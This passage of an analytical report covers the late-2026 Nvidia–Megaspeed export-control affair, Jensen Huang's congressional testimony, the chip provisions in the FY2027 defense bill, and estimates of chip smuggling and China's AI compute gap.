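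China has already put this kind of pressure on the Netherlands. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. Honda had to cut car production in North America, although neither Honda nor the United States was a party to the dispute.

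## The December hearings and the defense bill

Jensen Huang answered questions from House members on December 1, 2026, and from senators at a public committee hearing two days later. That day, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, agreed to put all three chip bills into the defense bill. The compromise text appeared on the evening of December 8. It limits licensed chip sales to China, but an early press account does not mention location checks or chipmaking equipment.

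### The House interview

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China interviewed Huang on December 1, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the closed-door questioning lasted more than 11 hours.

The chairs had asked for a transcribed interview instead of a briefing. Witnesses in such interviews are often not under oath, but knowingly lying to Congress about something important can be a crime even then. A transcript also lets members compare Huang's answers with what he told the Senate.

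They could also compare them with the answers of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who had agreed to an interview on December 2. The chair of one House panel said Nvidia's lawyer had "absolutely contradicted" Huang, according to the headline of another Newsweek report, which Mollman and Feldman link to. A contradiction would not prove that either man lied, since they may have known or remembered different things. It would matter most if it concerned Megaspeed, because Nvidia's liability depends partly on who in the company knew what about that customer.

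### What Huang told the Senate

Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He apologized for falling short of Nvidia's standards, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had already apologized to employees in November, so his testimony about smuggling was the more important news.

"Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," Huang told Scott, referring to computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were smuggled to China. Federal prosecutors had been bringing cases over such shipments for more than a year.

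The admission probably does Nvidia little legal harm, because other companies build most of the computers that contain its chips and are normally the exporters. But the admission weakens Nvidia's political case against the Chip Security Act. The company can no longer suggest that there is little smuggling for location checks to catch, though it can still argue that the checks are costly or insecure.

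Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He said the company had not knowingly diverted its technology, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). "Knowingly" matters because the export regulations count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. A general belief that smuggling happens does not make Nvidia aware that a particular order is suspicious. After this testimony, though, the company would find it harder to explain ignoring warning signs in a new order.

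Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had. This is more cautious than Nvidia's earlier statement that investigators had "debunked" the claim. The Korea Times adds that "the company", apparently Megaspeed, had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. If so, Nvidia's inspections are weaker evidence that the chips stayed where they belonged. A customer's refusal to allow an inspection is also a reason for a seller to ask more questions.

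Huang testified that he had given Alice Huang no sensitive information about Nvidia and that he did not think she was a spy, The Korea Times reported. In November, President Donald Trump had quoted him as saying only that he'd had no idea she was a spy. His belief is weak evidence about whether she was one, because an intelligence service would have tried to hide that from him. Investigators can more easily test his denial that he shared information, by looking for messages, files and witnesses.

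The hearing also revealed that Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make administration officials available to assure the board about his return, Mollman and Feldman reported. The board had cited input from senior levels of the government when it reinstated him. If the White House volunteered that input while the president was campaigning for Huang, the input was less independent than the board's statement suggested.

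### The hardest exchanges

Scott, a South Carolina Republican, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" and remained so. He told Huang that he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott also asked whether "supposedly American companies" could handle the country's most sensitive technology without permanent oversight.

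Elizabeth Warren, the committee's ranking member, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators, to justify selling chips to China. She said the main questions were how he had spent years putting security at risk for profit and why the government had let him.

The accusation about investors could have legal consequences, because executives can face civil or criminal liability for misleading shareholders about something important. An accuser would have to show that a particular statement was false and, in a fraud case, that Huang knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. His new view of smuggling does not prove that he disbelieved his earlier statements when he made them. Warnings from Nvidia's staff before he made those statements would be much stronger evidence.

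Other senators criticized Huang's judgment. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, Mollman and Feldman reported. Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who cosponsored the MATCH Act, questioned his credibility and wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors, who could explain what Huang had told them before they praised his candor and what the administration had said about the security risk.

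### The Justice Department's investigation

The Justice Department is also investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times. Prosecutors can issue subpoenas and ask other governments for help, so they may learn things Nvidia's own inquiry could not.

Trump had said in November that the attorney general had no evidence that Huang broke the law, but Megaspeed's records or former staff could still provide some. Even if prosecutors brought no charges, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could bring a civil case over any illegal export.

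### Lutnick and the unanswered questions

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not testify alongside Huang. His hearing was due on December 17. Mollman and Feldman reported that the committee had authorized a subpoena in case he did not appear voluntarily, whereas according to an earlier report it had already subpoenaed him.

Of the witnesses, Lutnick could best explain why Commerce waited until November to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Huang could describe Nvidia's own checks and his conversations with officials, but he could not speak for the government. Scott said the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it", and he planned to demand that Nvidia preserve every relevant document, however tangential.

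Senators also still lacked a reliable account of where Megaspeed's chips were. Huang said Nvidia had no proof of smuggling, but that did not establish the chips' location, particularly if Megaspeed had refused some inspections. An inventory by serial number would do more to answer the question than further testimony.

### Scott's agreement on the three bills

Scott approved adding the chip measures to the defense bill on the day he questioned Huang. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, citing people familiar with the talks, reported in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) that his was the last approval needed because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As chair of the Senate committee responsible for export controls, Scott could by custom have kept them out.

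Scott backed the same three bills that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had promoted in November: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The three House chairs had also asked for a fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, which was not on Scott's list. However, the new version of the AI OVERWATCH Act reportedly also covered Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad.

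In his opening statement that morning, Scott had complained about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. The Chip Security Act deals most directly with the first two. The AI OVERWATCH Act mainly covers sales that companies make openly under licence, not the ones that had alarmed him.

The wording could still change after Scott gave his approval. About four days later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat on the Banking Committee, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, IO+ reported on December 8. Gallego was not one of the leaders whose consent the negotiators needed, so he may have been describing only his own objections. He still expected Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology, which suggests that he objected to the bill's scope rather than its purpose.

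The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to argue against the MATCH Act on December 9 and 10, by which time the defense bill was already public. If the bill contained the act, he would have to persuade members to reopen a finished compromise or defeat the whole bill. If it did not, the Netherlands would have a reprieve at least until the new Congress returned to the subject.

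### The White House

The White House had opposed the bills in August, but it does not appear to have publicly threatened a veto before the text came out. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted more military spending and money for the Iran war. That gives him a strong reason to accept provisions he dislikes, but he could still veto the bill, as he did with a defense bill in 2020.

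Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. No public evidence shows that anyone struck such a deal, and Nvidia had reinstated Huang ten days before Scott gave his approval.

The administration's influence is easier to see in the bill's wording, because one of the confirmed chip provisions closely follows a rule BIS issued in January.

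### The text of December 8

The compromise is a new bill named for Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions. Besides military programs, it covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests, and its last division is for "other matters". It also provides for a joint explanatory statement, which Congress uses when negotiators settle a defense bill without a formal conference committee. Its separate study of the Defense Department's semiconductor requirements appears, from the title, to be unrelated to exports.

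The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti described two export provisions in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). The first would require Commerce to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. This is the central ban of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Faisal, relying on Bloomberg, had reported a few days earlier that the ban would last at least 18 months.

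None of the earlier versions named Belarus, but they let the Secretary of State add countries under US arms embargoes, which include Belarus. A more important difference is in how the buyers are described. The earlier bills also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, while RIA Novosti mentions only where a company is located or registered, which may be a simplification. If the final text were that narrow, Commerce would not have to refuse a licence to a Singapore subsidiary such as Alibaba's Apex, though BIS's own rules would still require a licence.

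The second provision limits total shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS has applied almost the same limit to the H200 since January, though RIA Novosti presents the provision as a tightening. The roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in storage in Hong Kong would fit under a 50% limit only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million.

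BIS can currently drop or raise the limit by issuing a new rule, without asking Congress. If the limit became law, the president would need Congress to agree to change it, unless the bill lets Commerce waive it.

The limit could also close the gap that earlier versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act left for new chips like the H20, if the law counts each model separately, as BIS does. A chip made only for China would then have no export allowance.

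A limit on H200-class sales makes sense only if some sales can continue, so the negotiators seem to have accepted Trump's H200 decision on roughly the terms his administration had set. Members who supported the AI OVERWATCH Act in order to stop those sales did not succeed, though the bill may still give them notice of each licence.

### How the provisions compare with the original bills

The first three rows of this table are based on reporting about the December 8 text, and the rest on reports from the days before it appeared.

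| Provision | Original bill | December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the strongest chips | House: only a temporary halt. Senate: a ban with no end date | Ban, reportedly for at least 18 months | Stronger than the House bill, weaker than the Senate bill |
| Limit on sales of less advanced chips | None | 50% of shipments for use in the United States | Added, apparently from BIS's January rule |
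| Countries of concern | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia in both bills | Belarus also named | Strengthened slightly |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days, or 60 in summer in the Senate bill | 30 days | Largely kept, if the reports were right |
| Chinese use of chips in data centers abroad | No direct restriction | Restriction backed by Senator Dave McCormick | Added, if the reports were right |
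| Chip Security Act | Location verification for every covered chip within 180 days | Leaders and Scott agreed to include the act | Weakened by June, inclusion unconfirmed |
| MATCH Act | 150 days for allies to match US rules, then US controls | Leaders and Scott agreed to include it, but Gallego expected a possible delay | House version weakened in April, inclusion unconfirmed |

RIA Novosti's report does not mention the last two acts, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission does not show that negotiators dropped them. The Chip Security Act had drawn no opposition in committee, and nobody is known to have asked for its removal in December. Gallego's remarks and the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act give more reason to doubt that it survived.

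If the two confirmed provisions alone became law, not much would change immediately. BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for Blackwell chips and limits H200 sales, which Nvidia had stopped anyway. The provisions would mainly prevent Trump from relaxing those policies on his own, for instance in a trade deal with China. Smugglers would face no new checks on where chips are, and Chinese factories could still buy and repair Dutch machines under the existing rules.

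### The votes and the steps left

Neither chamber had voted on the compromise when it appeared. The House had last voted on the defense bill in July, passing it narrowly. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes that vote as largely along party lines. A July motion to take up the Senate's version had fallen short of the 60 votes it needed.

Four steps remained:

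1. The House Rules Committee sets the terms of debate. House leaders can skip this step by using a faster procedure, but the bill then needs two-thirds of the votes.
2. The House votes. With terms set by the Rules Committee, a simple majority is enough.
3. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, and then a simple majority to pass the bill. If the Senate changes anything, the House has to vote again.
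4. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

The bill looked harder to pass in the Senate. Even if all 53 Republicans voted to end debate, they would need seven Democrats, and most Democrats had opposed the July motion because of the war with Iran. The chip provisions gave some of them a reason to vote yes, but Schumer, who had sponsored the MATCH Act, would have less reason to help if negotiators had left it out.

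Negotiators released the previous year's defense bill on December 7, 2025. The House passed it three days later by 312 votes to 112, the Senate passed it on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day. At the same pace, the House would vote on December 11, 2026, before Lutnick testified, and the Senate would vote on December 18, the day after his testimony.

The outgoing Congress had little time to spare, because its term ends at noon on January 3, 2027. If the bill reached Trump after December 22, the ten days he has to sign or veto it, not counting Sundays, would run past that deadline, and he could kill the bill by not signing it. Congress could not override him, and the new Congress would have to start again with a new bill.

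## What the affair does and does not show about chip policy

Members of Congress had to judge the chip provisions while people still disagreed about what the scandal meant. Some blamed Nvidia, others blamed the Commerce Department or the president, and still others thought the affair had nothing to do with export law. Each view implies a different remedy, and none settles whether the United States gains or loses by selling advanced chips to China.

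### Competing readings

Representative John Moolenaar blamed Nvidia. On the day the company announced Huang's resignation, he said it "must now change its corporate practices", according to *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026). The best support for his view is Nvidia's changing account of Megaspeed's chips. In October 2025 Nvidia said its visits had found "no evidence of diversion", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia audited Megaspeed later that year at the government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

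Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses. That would largely settle where the chips were, but a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from chips in a warehouse, so Nvidia would still have had reason to ask why so many were there. This concern does not depend on the affair. According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks by October 2, four weeks before news broke of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

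China's state-run Global Times treated the scandal as a private matter. *US lawmakers' China chip push over Nvidia CEO's personal controversy* (Deng, 2026) cites experts who questioned whether the scandal affected national security, and one who compared the lawmakers' campaign to McCarthyism. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but part of the argument is sound. An affair does not break export rules, no published evidence shows that Huang gave away secrets, and the sponsors had written their bills months before the scandal. But the argument fails for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had to judge whether that customer was honest, and its chief executive was close to the woman who ran it.

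Others think the laws are adequate but weakly enforced. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which the smugglers all used shell companies and false paperwork, while the agency policing them was short of money. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how chips get past the controls, including through purchases by universities. Kondi also blames gaps in enforcement and in coordination between countries. Smuggling was already illegal, and Commerce could have used its existing powers to restrict Megaspeed in 2025. The same officials might be just as slow to enforce a new law. But better enforcement would not have stopped Megaspeed from renting chips to Alibaba, which was probably legal. Tatlow therefore thinks the real problem was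 that the controls were too soft.

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and other Democrats stress Trump's ties to Huang. Trump could approve Nvidia's sales, owned its stock and campaigned for Huang to get his job back as chief executive. Critics worry that nobody outside the White House can tell whether any of this changed a licensing decision. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues for letting Congress limit how far Trump can loosen the controls. ChinaTalk also sees a diplomatic advantage, because a president bound by law could tell Xi Jinping that the matter was out of his hands. That might make Beijing less likely to retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, although the limit would also leave Trump with less to offer in a trade deal.

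Finally, some opponents of the bills think supporters are using the scandal to pass measures that would hurt American companies. Tiahrt wanted a defense bill without these measures. Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project, makes the case more fully in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He complains that coverage of the scandal takes the value of export controls for granted. He also thinks a few large American companies lobbied for the controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors. As a precedent, he cites the 1990s, when Washington treated encryption as a weapon and then backed down after businesses and civil society groups revolted.

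The encryption comparison has a weakness, since anyone can copy software but very few factories can make advanced chips. Mueller's argument about the debate itself is better supported. In November, several congressional leaders cited the news about Huang in support of three bills, one of which does not concern Nvidia's customers.

### Questions the scandal can answer

Investigators can use emails, sales records and testimony to find out whether Nvidia ignored warnings about Megaspeed, and perhaps whether Alice Huang influenced what Jensen Huang told Trump. The answers could justify fines, new disclosure rules or replacing the chief executive.

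Even if true, the allegations would not show whether Huang was right about China. In an interview recorded in October 2026, he said of the restrictions, "I think we made a mistake", and noted that China has more AI researchers than any other country (Carbonaro, 2026, *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*). Even if a Chinese agent had suggested those arguments to him, that would not affect whether they are true. In her Straits Times column *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that the reports sank his case "whether he was wrong or right". This fairly describes the political effect of the reports, which is not a reason to reject his case.

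Huang's credibility matters for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as his long-standing denial of chip smuggling, which he dropped in December. The larger question is whether sales to China help or harm the United States, and there is enough public evidence to assess that without relying on his word.

### How many chips smugglers moved

If most of the chips China wants arrive anyway, the controls cost American companies sales without denying China much. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling: 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5.

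Epoch AI approached the number from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations, for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody caught. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

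If half of the 282,000 alleged chips reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled would be about 560,000 (282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25). Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, which would put the total between about 180,000 and 1.4 million.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, but their sales are much harder to estimate, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for a typical seller. This method gives a median of about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the export side.

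The two results are close, but both ranges are very wide. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions, and Nvidia now says it has found nearly all of Megaspeed's chips. The model already includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were smuggled, so removing them would lower the estimate by less than their share of the alleged diversions.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range | Main evidence |
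|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Sellers and online listings |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The CNAS figure, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Smuggling cases and sellers |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks.

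Trade records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $30,000 per chip, roughly what Megaspeed agreed to pay for H100s in servers, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for a little over 100,000 chips. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries where they were sent, so a Malaysian-made server that passed through Hong Kong could appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

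Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is roughly right globally, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but they provide about a third of China's. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China had legally bought before the April 2025 restriction were equivalent to 220,000 H100s, and smuggled chips added about three times as much calculating speed.

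These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China. The controls have clearly leaked on a large scale, but they have also made chips harder to get. Smuggled ones can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

### The gap in computing power

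Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to a report by Epoch AI. Their combined computing power will equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of the American total, according to an essay from the Hudson Institute.

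Even Huawei's total overstates China's independence. Epoch AI expects about 510,000 of this year's chips to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and the previous year's best chip contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to a teardown. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

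The gap is also visible in individual data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were in the buildings.

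The estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028.

| | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's production | 23 million | 2026 |
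| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | Late 2026 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | Through 2025 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | Late 2026 |
| Licensed H200s that reached mainland China | about 40,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 |

The 7% figure compares two sites and does not describe the two countries as a whole. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China had more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States. China therefore has plenty of buildings and electricity, and mainly lacks good chips. The controls were meant to cause this shortage, although Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia for some years without them.

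The effect on Chinese AI models is less obvious. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the model race, with strong recent releases such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Chinese developers may be getting more out of each chip, or they may have more good chips than the figures for legal chips suggest. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, at least one of China's best models relied partly on smuggled chips, and stricter enforcement could widen the gap.

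### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Huang mainly warned that Chinese developers would learn to do without Nvidia. His warning gained some support on December 1, 2026, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as the code DeepSeek uses in its live service. Other companies can now copy it instead of working out for themselves how to leave Nvidia's CUDA platform.

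The performance is good. Users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for an answer to start, and it then arrived at about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). DeepSeek said the chips were already handling large-scale user traffic.

DeepSeek reported that each chip took in almost 930,000 input tokens a second, but 97% of them repeated earlier requests and came from stored results. Each chip therefore processed only about 26,000 new tokens a second.

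DeepSeek's figures are also for running a finished model, which is easier to do on weaker chips than training a new one. The research firm SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still served most of its output from Western hardware. The new release shows progress since then in running models, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek can train its best models without Nvidia chips.

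### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

In 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said of Chinese researchers, "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own", PC Gamer reported. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers' share reached 41%. The newsletter Geopolitechs warns that customers and developers could become so used to local products that the door would be "effectively shut" to Nvidia even if Washington eased the controls.

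The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. China set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad US controls. SemiAnalysis compares the present with the 2010s, when China pushed out Google and built up its own internet companies. Mueller himself mentions that China launched a $47 billion fund in 2024 and has tried to discourage purchases from Nvidia. If Beijing would have pursued its own chips whatever Washington did, the controls cannot be the main cause.

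Sales since 2025 offer a partial test, because Washington loosened the rules twice. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, that would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business, supported the H200 sales as a return to longstanding American policy. Neither view was properly tested, because relatively few of the chips were sold, and Beijing was the main obstacle. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. Nvidia's accounts suggest it sold perhaps 100,000, still a small fraction of three million.

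This counts against the claim that sales would keep China dependent, at least for chips in the H200's class. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without any controls. By 2025 Beijing had seen Washington block sales of one chip after another, which gave it good reason to distrust the next offer. The controls may have reinforced a policy China already had.

A policy of buying Chinese chips cannot by itself produce more of them. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Since Huawei already sells everything it can make, a competitor's exit does not make it grow faster in the short run. Extra profits and better software help it later, but for now memory and chipmaking machines limit its output. Nvidia's warning that Chinese companies would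 challenge it around the world looks premature while Huawei cannot fill its orders at home.

The evidence suggests that restricting chips increased Chinese demand for local ones and pushed developers to adapt their software, while restricting chipmaking machines and memory kept the supply of local chips small. So far the limits on supply have mattered more. The case for restricting chips alone would be harder to make.

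Estimates of smuggled chips and data center capacity cannot show whether China having fewer chips makes the United States safer. Supporters of the controls expect computing power to decide who leads in military technology. Mueller argues that AI is mostly civilian and that faster chips do not give a country dominance over others. Someone who agrees with him could accept every figure above and still oppose the controls.

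### Which problems the bills would have prevented

The AI OVERWATCH Act would have done nothing about Megaspeed, because ordinary sales to Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence at the time. It might have helped with licensed sales. Mills reports that Commerce approved H200s for a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the trade blacklist. The bill would have given two committees the buyer's name 30 days in advance, and a staff member could have discovered both facts. Congress would still have needed enough votes to overcome a veto, so the bill would probably have embarrassed the department without blocking the sale. The bill's ban on Blackwell chips would have prevented nothing so far, because Commerce has not licensed any for China.

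The Chip Security Act fits the documented smuggling best. A non-working replica, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, might fool an inspector, but it would lack the secret key the missing chip uses to respond to a location check. At Megaspeed, these checks could have shown within days which chips were running in Malaysia. Chips in a warehouse would not have responded, but Nvidia would at least have had a list of machines to look for. However, the June text would also let Commerce accept periodic audits, and Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed failed to account for 50,000 chips. The bill would therefore have made a difference only if Commerce had chosen location checks over audits.

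The MATCH Act would not have prevented any part of the affair. The best evidence for the bill concerns Huawei, whose output depends on Chinese factories that cannot yet make enough memory or match TSMC's processors. The bill would restrict chipmaking machines for both SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. It would not have stopped Huawei from stockpiling foreign processors and memory, which went into many of its chips in 2025 and 2026.

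The original versions of all three bills would have let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and renting chips to them was Megaspeed's best-documented business. Commerce restricted such rentals by rule in November, and the December version of the AI OVERWATCH Act reportedly restricts them too. None of the bills would have required Huang to disclose a relationship with a customer's executive or Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed sooner.
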